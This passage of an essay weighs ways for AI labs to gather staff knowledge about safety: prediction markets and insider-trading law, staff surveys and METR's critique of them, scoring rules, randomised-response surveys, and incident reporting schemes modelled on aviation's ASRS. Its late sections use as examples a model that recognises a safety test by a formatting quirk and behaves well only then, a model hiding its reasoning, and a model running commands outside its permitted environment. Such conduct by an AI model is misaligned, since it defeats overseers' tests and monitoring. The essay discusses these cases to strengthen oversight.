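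- Keep the internal market private but continuously publish the share price it implies, and have its traders announce their ordinary share trades beforehand.

Hanson acknowledged that the rules of the time suited none of them. The last is the least attractive for an AI lab, because the public, including anyone looking for a weakness to attack, would learn from a sudden fall in the published figure that something had gone wrong.

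Anthropic has considered something close to the second. In July 2026 The Information reported that the company might require all employees to sell shares through preset plans, which fix the amount, timing and price of sales in advance. Companies normally use these plans for executives and some finance and legal staff. According to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic wanted information to keep flowing freely among its staff after the listing. It was unclear at the time whether the company had decided.

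Such a rule restricts what employees do with their shares instead of what they may know, which suits a safety market. An engineer whose share sales were scheduled in January can't profit by selling in response to a price she sees in March. But as Hanson describes the law, people escape liability only if they committed to a trade before learning the information. An engineer who looks at the market every morning might struggle to find a day when she could honestly start a new trading plan.

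### Employees who bet on public markets

Preset share plans don't cover bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, where anyone can bet on a lab's next release. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* gives the example of an Anthropic employee trading Kalshi contracts on the timing of a model release. The law can still apply to such trades. According to Skadden's *How to Stay Ahead of the Risk That Your Insiders Could Trade* (2026), all event contracts on US-regulated exchanges currently count as swaps under the Commodity Exchange Act, and the legal risk extends to information that would never move a share price.

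Prosecutors brought an insider trading case against a Google software engineer on 27 May 2026. According to *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the complaint alleges that the engineer looked up confidential company data, risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket contracts in the last months of 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The data were the rankings in Google's "Year in Search", a list of popular searches with no obvious bearing on safety or on Google's share price. Sidley's *Prediction Market "Insider Trading" Revisited* (2026) reports that the charges are commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and that the federal commodities regulator filed a civil complaint the same day.

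OpenAI fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't name the employee or describe the trades. Bets on its products had already drawn suspicion. The Information found that four Polymarket accounts together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out two days before that deadline. The accounts may have belonged to employees or to outsiders who got lucky. There was plenty of money to win, since bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million, according to Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI*.

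Companies' rules differ in how much they forbid. OpenAI prohibits using its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Intelligize contrasts this with the gunmaker Smith & Wesson, which bars employees from taking any position connected to the company. Apple formally restricted its employees' use of prediction markets in November 2026 (AppleInsider, *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets*, 2026). A ban like Smith & Wesson's would be clearer for a safety researcher, because almost everything she believes about her employer's models comes from confidential work.

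A lab with an internal market would have more need of such a ban, because employees could use the internal prices to bet on outside markets. If a release by June were priced at 15% internally and 60% on Polymarket, any employee who could see both prices would know which way to bet. The internal market itself, as Hanson notes, stays clear of gambling law because the company provides the stakes.

The forum comment about the risk of extinction also proposes subsidising public markets to draw out what insiders know and keep policymakers informed about the labs. It concedes that this could leak dangerous information and lead insiders to change their behaviour in undesirable ways. A more immediate problem is that the insiders with the most to reveal could lose their jobs or face prosecution for trading. If they obeyed the rules, the 40% chance Polymarket gave to a pause at Anthropic came from people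 who had never seen the model.

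## Surveys and scored forecasts that need no trading

A lab can also survey its engineers to find out what they believe. A survey needs no opening price or fund to cover losses, and it includes people who agree with their colleagues as well as those who would bet against them. Axios' anonymous sources left open whether 3% or 60% of engineers think the newest models are too dangerous to release, and a survey could answer that. Twenty engineers picked at random would be enough to distinguish between those two figures, provided they all answered honestly. If the true share were 3%, three or more of the twenty would call the models too dangerous only about 2% of the time. If it were 60%, six or fewer would do so less than 1% of the time.

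### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

Anthropic listed an "internal model use survey" in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. Later surveys have helped Anthropic judge whether a model can do the work of the company's researchers, which is one of the thresholds in its safety framework.

The best-documented survey concerns Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy to be informative, so its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on the answers of 16 employees. METR, an independent organisation that tests labs' models and reviews their safety claims, describes the questions in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher, within three months, given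 modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Eleven people chose that answer and five did not. Anthropic then contacted the five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But Anthropic acknowledged to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct its report.

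METR objected mainly to the answer options. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic would have got a unanimous "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely (<1%)" or letting people enter any percentage. It also thought the wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities. The survey's introduction described it as a main input on "ruling out or in" the threshold, and the crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

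METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even so, contacting only the people who gave alarming answers biases the result, because an employee who said "unlikely" after imagining too high a threshold had no chance to revise that answer upwards.

Sixteen people is also a small sample. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had said "unlikely" from the start, up to about 17% of the staff could have disagreed (at 95% confidence). Anthropic can reach more people, since it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers about how they used Claude in their daily work.

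METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without automating any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the original risk report.

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its supporting software. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as they had with Opus 4.6, but this time it didn't. It called the results "consistent with" the model not being able to replace such an employee. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this was the wrong test, because the same answers were consistent with the model being able to.

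According to the same system card, the main evidence was Anthropic's daily use of the model, not the survey. The Responsible Scaling Officer made a qualitative judgment after talking to employees and watching their research. This brings engineers' views directly to a decision-maker, but it leaves no record of how many people said what. Anthropic conceded that it was hard to make the basis for the judgment clear to others.

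The AI research section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no new staff survey. Anthropic again relied on daily use, along with benchmark trends and a test of whether the model could diagnose problems that the company's engineers had already solved.

OpenAI and Google were among the companies that gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A staff survey would suit OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version sets one threshold at a model that helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would, and the researchers are the obvious people to ask whether a model helps them that much.

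### Can engineers judge their own speed?

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive Mythos Preview made them, compared with having no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4 times. Anthropic estimated that its overall research progress had sped up less than twofold, because research also depends on computing power. METR said in its contribution to the September system card that it suspected staff had overestimated the effect. The researcher Hjalmar Wijk expressed similar doubts about Opus 4.5 in a thread that the forum user wunan reposted. Heavy users of that model had reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of over 3.

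METR has good reason to distrust such answers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) recall in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that AI tools made tasks take 20% longer in METR's early 2025 trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown result is now out of date, and METR couldn't measure the current effect reliably in a second trial, partly because many developers refused to work without AI. But the first trial showed that people can misjudge even the direction of an effect on their own work.

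People can also judge correctly how much faster AI makes them but misjudge how much value it adds. METR (2026) asked technical workers about speed and value separately, because someone who uses AI to finish extra tasks that weren't worth doing will report a large gain in speed. Still, the reports from Anthropic's staff may be roughly accurate. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from this figure and calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

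Surveys are more reliable when they ask what employees have seen. An engineer can observe whether a monitor crashed last week, but not how long a task would have taken without AI. METR later used staff surveys as one of several sources when it measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes the 11-week assessment, which also covered computing power, staffing, model performance and interviews with about 15 employees.

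### Scoring one person's forecasts

If a question will have an observable answer, the lab can ask each engineer for a probability and later score it. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the probability of "yes" and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An engineer who gives a 30% chance that a monitor will be ready on time scores 0.09 if it is late and 0.49 if it is ready. Lower scores are better, and the average over many questions is the mean squared error that Cowgill and Zitzewitz used to compare markets with experts.

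Honesty gives the best expected score. If an engineer believes the probability is p and reports q, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. If she believes the probability is 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting it honestly and 0.25 for saying 50% to please her manager.

The penalty for slight flattery is small, though. Over 40 questions like this one, someone who always said 50% would beat an equally well-informed honest colleague about 6% of the time, and someone who always said 40% would win about 19% of the time. Scores can expose gross flattery within a quarter or two, but they won't stop people from shifting their forecasts by a few points if managers can see who said what, so the lab should show managers only the combined forecast. For rare events, Brier scores are no more informative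 than a market's record, because answering 0% when the true chance is 1% worsens the score by an average of only 0.0001 per question.

A list of individual forecasts contains more information than a market price. If 18 engineers put the chance of a safety problem at 5% and two put it at 70%, the average is 11.5%, which would look unremarkable as a market price. Someone who holds the names in confidence can ask those two what they have seen.

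### Averages, corrections and Delphi rounds

Averaging forecasts works badly when people hold different evidence. In the earlier example of ten weak signs, each engineer's forecast rose from 5% to about 7%, so the average is also about 7%. If the signs are independent, the correct forecast given all ten is 75%.

Forecasting projects often correct for this by pushing the average away from 50%, on the theory that a group knows more than its typical member. Here that would make the estimate worse. Squaring the odds, for example, would turn 7% into less than 1%, as if the low forecast were evidence of safety, when every engineer has become more worried. The lab should instead ask each engineer for two numbers, the chance they would have given before their own observations and the chance they give now. An analyst can then combine the changes, allowing for engineers who saw the same thing.

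A market can add up such evidence without an analyst, because each trader starts from the current price and moves it a little further. Delphi, a method the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, does something similar with questionnaires. Each engineer privately gives a probability and a reason. A facilitator sends everyone the range of answers and the reasons, without names, and everyone answers again, usually for two or three rounds. If four people are worried because of one faulty test, the group will see that in their reasons.

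Engineers in a Delphi survey may move their answers towards the middle just to avoid standing out. Leadership should therefore see the first-round answers as well as the final ones, and ask about any large change that came without a new argument.

Experiments support polls about as much as they support markets. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade on geopolitical questions or to state probabilities and receive Brier scores. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the polls. But the polls were more accurate when forecasters worked in teams and the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result for excessive caution. Their advantage was greatest early in long-running questions, when a warning is most useful.

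Graefe and Armstrong (2011) compared Delphi, markets and ordinary meetings in a laboratory experiment with 227 people, and found no significant overall difference in accuracy. Participants found the market the hardest to use. The questions were factual and nobody was given special information about them, so the experiment can't show which method best gathers dispersed knowledge. In the experiments by Healy and colleagues, people did have private clues, and an iterated poll closely related to Delphi beat the market.

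A scored poll looks at least as promising as a market for a few dozen cleared engineers. It takes more work to run, because the polls that beat markets used long records of past forecasts to set their weights and corrections. A lab that polled its staff only once would have little more than a simple average of their forecasts.

### Recording some "no" answers as "yes"

Some of the most useful questions are about past events, such as "In the past three months, has anyone asked you to leave a safety result out of a report?" An honest "yes" could end a career if it leaked, so the lab can give people deniability by adding random errors to the answers.

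The software leaves every "yes" alone but records a random 20% of "no" answers as "yes". If p is the share of staff who truly answer "yes", the expected share of recorded "yes" answers is p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.8p. If 60 of 200 staff show "yes", the estimate is

(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 12.5%,

or about 25 people. The other 35 recorded "yes" answers are errors that the software introduced, so any particular "yes" is true only 42% of the time.

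This protection makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error is about 4 points, compared with 2.3 if the lab had asked directly and everyone had told the truth. The 200 scrambled answers are as informative as 67 honest direct ones, so the method is worth using only if it makes people much more honest.

Deniability also depends on what managers already suspect and how often the survey is repeated. A manager who already thinks it 60% likely that a certain engineer complained would be 88% sure after seeing her recorded "yes". If the software drew new random errors every month, someone who always answered "no" would show three "yes" records in a row less than 1% of the time, so three in a row would expose a real complaint. The software can prevent this by keeping each person's random draw the same for as long as the question stays the same. Having an outside operator hold the records and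 show managers only totals is better still.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested the method, which they call hard garbling, at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. The company's senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was. The researchers surveyed 2,245 workers by phone about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors. They randomly divided the workers into nine groups, which received different combinations of techniques, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. Some workers answered direct questions, while for others the survey automatically recorded some "no" answers as "yes".

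| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Implied rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | 290% | 5.9% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 271% | 6.7% |
| Threats | 9.9% | 45% | 14.4% |

Reports of each type rose by between 4 and 5 percentage points, though the percentage increases differ greatly. The same frightened workers may have held back on all three questions, but the pattern could also arise if the method confused a few per cent of workers into answering carelessly. Nobody can check the individual reports. Still, direct questions would have led the company to believe that physical harassment was about a quarter as common as the garbled answers implied.

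Boudreau and colleagues tried two gentler techniques, building rapport with workers and removing the labels that showed which team they belonged to, but neither significantly increased reporting. Removing the labels also made it impossible to calculate figures for each team. Where those figures were available, they showed that harassment was not confined to a few managers and that victims were often isolated in their teams. A promise of anonymity may reassure people less than knowing that innocent colleagues' records also show a "yes".

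An AI lab would struggle to produce such team figures. In a safety team of ten where nobody has a complaint, the software would still record two complaints on average, and one real complaint would be impossible to detect. Garbling is better at showing leadership that a problem exists across the company than at identifying which team has it.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answer

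Nobody can score an answer to "Do you think this model hides its goals?" if no test can settle the matter. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty anyway. Each person gives an opinion and also predicts what share of colleagues will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

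score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

A second score rewards accurate predictions, so people have no reason to distort those to make their own answer look surprising.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Imagine that either 40% or 10% of a lab's engineers are privately worried about the model, and that everyone starts out thinking the two equally likely. A worried engineer takes her own worry as evidence for 40% and predicts that 34% of her colleagues will say "yes". An engineer who isn't worried predicts 22%. If everyone else is honest, the scores are:

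| Answer | Score if 40% are worried | Score if 10% are worried | Expected by a worried engineer | Expected by an unworried engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | +0.42 | −0.83 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| "No" | −0.20 | +0.16 | −0.12 | +0.02 |

Both do best by telling the truth, even though the organisers never learn whether the model hides its goals.

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) used the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices. They told one group that the size of the researchers' donation to charity would depend on how truthful the group's answers were according to Prelec's formula. In that group 1.7% admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. A lab would want to hear this kind of admission, though few people in the survey made it.

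Prelec's proof assumes that there are many respondents, that they interpret evidence in the same way, and that everyone else is honest. If all the engineers agreed to give the opposite of their real opinions, nobody would gain by being the only honest one. Predictions can also be wrong. After a news story about frightened employees, engineers might expect 60% of their colleagues to be worried when only 30% are, and every honest "yes" would lose 0.69 points. Few people will work through the formula, so most have to trust that honest answers score best. An engineer who fears dismissal is unlikely to risk an honest answer for a small prize.

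The method also rewards people for answering sincerely, whether or not they are right. If every engineer has misread the same dashboard, the lab will get honest but mistaken answers.

### What the numbers leave out

If leadership learns from a survey that about 25 of 200 staff were asked to leave out a safety result, it still doesn't know which result, which model or who asked. A text box for details would help, but in a specialised team even a two-sentence description of a test can identify the person who ran it. Stronger anonymity protections also make it harder to ask respondents follow-up questions.

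Follow-up questions are worth asking. In Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, several of the five employees who gave alarming answers seem to have meant something other than what the survey measured. A lab could keep that benefit and avoid the bias by having someone outside the management chain interview a random selection of respondents, including those who gave reassuring answers. Interviews can also reveal things that a questionnaire wouldn't have asked about. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 using its own tests, Anthropic's written answers, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher.

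Low response rates can hide the people a lab most needs to hear from. If 120 of 200 staff reply and 12 of them report a problem, the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, depending on how many of the other 80 also know of one. If the lab shared the results with staff and set a date for a named executive to respond, people who stay silent because they expect nothing to change would at least have a reason to answer.

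Surveys are also slow. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later, so a quarterly survey could have missed the period in between. An engineer who finds that a monitor has stopped recording needs to tell someone that day, with the log attached.

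## Confidential incident reporting in aviation, medicine and rail

That engineer needs a recipient who reads reports promptly, can call back with questions and won't tell her manager who sent them. Airlines, hospitals and railways have run such schemes for decades. The largest is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report hazards and near misses, including ones they caused themselves.

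### One report, from form to database

Suppose a pilot misreads a chart at night, descends too early and notices in time to climb. She reports the mistake on a form with her name and contact details in the top section, called the identification strip. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, partly to spot hazards that need an immediate warning. The analysts are pilots, mechanics and retired controllers, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time.

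If a report is unclear, an analyst telephones the pilot who filed it. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), about 16% of reports needed a call in 1979, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. The scheme asks for a name because analysts couldn't call an anonymous reporter to ask, for example, which chart was confusing.

NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot as proof that she reported, and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything in her account that could identify her and destroy the original. Her report is confidential until then and anonymous afterwards, because nobody at NASA can look up who wrote it.

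Analysts merge reports of the same event and code the most useful ones for a public database. If a chart is misleading, they also send an alert, without names, to whoever can change it. NASA can't order a correction, but in 2023 one alert led an FAA office to find that two of its charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and the office promised to correct them.

In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, written while he directed ASRS, Reynard says pilots also receive a letter of thanks, new forms and the latest safety newsletter with the returned strip. He thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

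### Why the regulator doesn't run it

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. The United pilots reported it to their company, which warned all its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*.

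The FAA opened a national reporting programme the following spring and promised to waive discipline in most cases. Pilots' and controllers' organisations still didn't trust it. Eisenbraun traces their distrust to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, in which they believed the agency had manipulated or left out the information they supplied. According to an official history quoted by Brown (2008) in *FAA History Lesson*, airlines had already tried their own anonymous schemes, which failed because pilots feared federal discipline.

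So the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. ASRS opened in April 1976 and took in 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It was soon receiving more than 5,000 a year, though its designers had expected 2,000. The FAA had offered to waive discipline under both schemes, which suggests that the change of recipient mattered a great deal. But the pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new scheme to their members.

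### What the immunity covers

ASRS reporters have two protections. The FAA may not use a report, or anything derived from it, as evidence against anyone. And if the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, such as radar, it will not fine the reporter or suspend her licence, provided that she meets the four conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021):

- She broke the rule by accident, not deliberately.
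- The event did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she should have known about it.

The FAA may still record that she broke the rule. Reports of crimes and accidents get neither protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with names attached.

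The original waiver was broader, since one report protected everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots over two years, while the agency completed 324, and that one airline had told its pilots to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Defenders replied that only about 3% of reports concerned enforcement, and the dispute led to a compromise that set the waiver's present conditions.

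Reporting kept growing after the amnesty was narrowed, so a broad amnesty can't have been essential. Reynard thought a scheme could conceivably start without waiving any penalties, but not without the ban on using reports as evidence.

### Why more reports may not mean more danger

| Period | Reports to ASRS |
|---|---|
| First quarter of operation, 1976 | 1,464 |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
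| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 |

The total number of safety reports had passed 2.3 million by April 2026, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, so the drop does not show that flying became safer.

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a lab has 100 near misses in a quarter and its staff report 10% of them. A year later, near misses have halved to 50, but staff trust the scheme more and report 40%. Reports have doubled from 10 to 20, and an executive who treats the count as a measure of danger will wrongly conclude that the lab has become more dangerous. Amy Edmondson's 1996 study of eight hospital units, *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found more recorded drug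 errors in units whose staff rated their nurse manager's leadership highly, probably because nurses there were more willing to mention them.

Report counts also mislead when an organisation wants them to be low. After the US government fired most of its air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a fall in near-collision reports as evidence that flying was as safe as before. *Aviation Safety* (Moore, 1987) describes how a consumer group obtained the raw reports from three of the agency's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database. The FAA later raised its 1983 total from 286 to 475 and its 1984 total from 299 to 589. In 1985 pilots reported 758 near collisions, yet there were only 24 mid-air collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

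A lab can better estimate how many incidents occur by comparing staff reports with a second source. If its automated monitors detect 40 incidents in a quarter, staff report 30, and 12 appear on both lists, staff reported 30% of the incidents the monitors detected. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the total was 30/0.3, or 100, and neither source recorded 42 of them. The estimate will be too low if staff mostly report the conspicuous incidents that monitors also detect.

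### A collision that reports had foreshadowed

The FAA had such a second source for the airspace around Reagan National Airport in Washington but didn't use it well. On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided there, killing 67 people. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, described the earlier warnings to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). Airline pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport in under five years, or about 18 a year. Position data showed helicopters and aeroplanes passing within one nautical mile and 400 feet of each other about 390 times a month.

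Most of those encounters may have been harmless, so the gap doesn't show how many close calls pilots didn't report. By a stricter measure, helicopters on two routes came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing aeroplane 5.6 times a month.

The FAA's software also flagged 874 events in the area for review over three years. Reviewers, who were mainly checking whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none of them as a near collision. They didn't normally search the voluntary reports. Local staff already knew about the danger. After an earlier near miss, a working group had recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*, but the FAA did neither until after the crash.

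### Hospitals

Incident reporting systems in American hospitals miss many of the events they are meant to record. Reviewers for the US health department's inspector general examined the medical records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found 299 cases in which care had harmed the patient. The inspector general's office then asked the hospitals about 266 of these cases, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The hospitals had not captured 49% of the 266 in any reporting or surveillance system, and for another 16% it was unclear whether they had.

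*Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists the explanations hospitals gave for the missed events. Staff had considered 46% of them known complications or side effects rather than harm. Another 20% were hard to tell apart from the patient's illness, and 16% did not meet the hospital's criteria for a report. Only 8% were events that hospitals conceded they should have captured. Fear therefore doesn't seem to have been the main reason hospitals missed events.

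HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and that even fewer led to improvements. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to an outside body, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they had reported five of them.

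Hospitals may be improving, since the same office found in 2012 that they missed 86% of events, according to TechTarget. But a lab that copied their systems without agreeing on what counts as an incident would probably miss many incidents.

### Rail

Britain's rail scheme, CIRAS, puts more emphasis on replying to the person who made the report. It began in Scotland in 1996 and spread to the whole national network after the Ladbroke Grove crash killed 31 people in 1999. If a track worker thinks a shift pattern is exhausting the team, they can contact CIRAS, whose staff know the worker's name but leave it out when they write to the company responsible. CIRAS then passes the company's answer back to the worker.

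This suits employees who stay silent because they expect nothing to change, though the company can still reply that it sees no problem. Rail companies pay for the scheme, so it is less independent of the organisations it covers than ASRS is of the airlines. The United States has a separate rail scheme, which NASA runs with the railway regulator.

### What raises reporting, and whether it prevents harm

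Staff report more when an employer makes reporting easier and safer. Evans and colleagues (2007) tested a package of training, simpler ways to report and better feedback in South Australian hospitals, comparing ten units that received it with ten that did not. The units that received it filed about 60 more reports per 10,000 patient-days. The researchers did not assign units at random, and because they tested the changes together, they could not tell which ones increased reporting.

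American air traffic controllers submitted only about 1% of ASRS reports until they got their own voluntary reporting programme. Their share then rose to about 10% in 2010 and 2011, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Some of that increase may have come from the new programme automatically sending copies of reports to NASA, which runs ASRS, rather than from greater candour.

Evidence that reporting prevents accidents is much weaker. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". It can show that the FAA and others respond to its alerts, since they answered 108 of 130 in the first quarter. But alerts are now rare. NASA issued 36 in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports. Many reports repeat known problems, and some pilots presumably file mainly for legal protection.

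The Civil Aeronautics Board ended a voluntary scheme for reporting near misses after about three years because further statistics would be "merely repetitious", according to an early FAA notice. That reasoning makes sense for estimating how often near misses happen, but it would have meant discarding the one report that could have saved the TWA flight.

### Reports that wait for a match

Some people will report only if they know they aren't alone. *Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes letting people deposit reports with an intermediary so that nobody has to be the first to accuse a powerful colleague. The intermediary keeps each report sealed until someone else deposits a matching one, then releases both.

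The best-known example is Callisto, a service that American colleges began using in 2015 for reports of sexual assault. Students could save a dated account and choose to release it only if another student named the same attacker. Callisto reported that victims who visited its site were about five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and that about 15% of the people who used matching found a match. The difference in reporting rates is weak evidence of the site's effect because people who look for a reporting site are already more inclined to report.

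An escrow works badly when few people know about a problem. Suppose each engineer who notices one has a 10% chance of reporting it openly, but a 40% chance of depositing a report that needs one match:

| Engineers who noticed | Chance of at least one open report | Chance that the escrow releases a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 35% |
| 5 | 41% | 66% |
| 10 | 65% | 95% |

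The percentages are assumptions, but the pattern holds whenever people are much more willing to deposit a report than to file one openly. An escrow would suit complaints about a manager who repeatedly asks people to soften test results. It would work poorly for a report that a monitor has stopped recording, because the only engineer who noticed could wait indefinitely for a second report. Matching also needs a clear identifier, such as the name of a man whom two students report. Technical faults may lack one, since two engineers may describe the same fault in entirely different words.

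### What AI labs could borrow

Near misses at a lab might include a monitor that records nothing for a weekend, a model that gets more access during a test than its developers intended, or a team that evaluates the wrong version of a model. The late and incomplete evaluations that Anthropic found in its 2024 review would also have counted. A reporting scheme could have recorded them in the week they happened, while people still remembered why they happened.

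The strongest reason to copy aviation's incident reporting is that it would spread warnings between labs. Suppose one lab discovers that its models recognise a widely used safety test from a formatting quirk and behave well only when they see that quirk. If the lab fixes its copy of the test and tells only its own staff, as United did, every other lab that uses the test will keep trusting its scores.

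The recipient of the reports would need enough expertise to ask good questions and no power to punish the reporter. A regulator that can fine labs would face the same distrust the FAA did in 1975. METR has the expertise, but it also publishes judgments of labs' safety claims and relies on the labs for access, which could make both engineers and executives wary. A government research body without enforcement powers would be closer to NASA's position.

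Labs could also combine internal and outside reporting. Many American airlines run their own reporting schemes, and most of those send copies of the reports to ASRS. NASA warns that a company may be tempted to suppress reports that make it look bad, and an outside copy makes suppression harder.

At an AI lab, the immunity would have to come from the employer. Pilots fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away, but no regulator licenses AI engineers, who fear dismissal instead. Legal protections for people who report outside the company are a separate matter.

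### What would not transfer

ASRS can keep a pilot anonymous partly because so many others report to it. Airline and air taxi pilots sent it 4,695 reports in February 2026 alone. Specialised teams at an AI lab are too small to provide the same anonymity, and removing the lab's name doesn't help much when only a handful of companies train such models. ASRS's designers won over the pilots' organisations partly by agreeing to delete airlines' names and aircraft models from the database. Deleting the equivalent details from an AI report might leave nothing useful.

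The recipient could publish only the remedy, for example by advising every lab to check whether its models can recognise test prompts by their formatting. That would protect the engineer better and reveal fewer trade secrets, but other labs couldn't judge how serious the original problem was. The recipient's staff would also learn things that could move a listed lab's share price, so they would need limits on their trading.

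Labs have no common list of incident types, and the hospital findings suggest that this could limit reporting as much as fear does. An engineer who has often seen a model hide its reasoning may come to see it as normal, much as hospital staff regarded injuries as known complications. A list of observable events, such as "a monitor was off for more than an hour" or "a model ran a command outside its permitted environment", would help more than an instruction to report anything "serious", which would leave each engineer to guess what qualifies.

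A reporting scheme for a few labs would also be small. NASA expects about 75 reports a year from its scheme for contractors, according to PolicyRisk's *NASA Streamlines Secret Safety Tips from Space Contractors* (2026). At that volume, an expert could read every report and phone every author, but there would be too few reports to reveal trends.

### Existing schemes for AI

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, is modelled on aviation incident reporting but relies mostly on news stories, so it can't include a near miss that was never made public. In October 2024 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that also helps run a data-sharing programme for American aviation, started an exchange where organisations can submit AI incidents and receive anonymised data about incidents at other organisations. The exchange grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against AI systems,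 so it is better suited to security breaches than to botched evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such sharing comes closest to the warning that United had no way to send to other airlines. But another lab learns of an engineer's near miss only if her employer finds out about it and chooses to share it.

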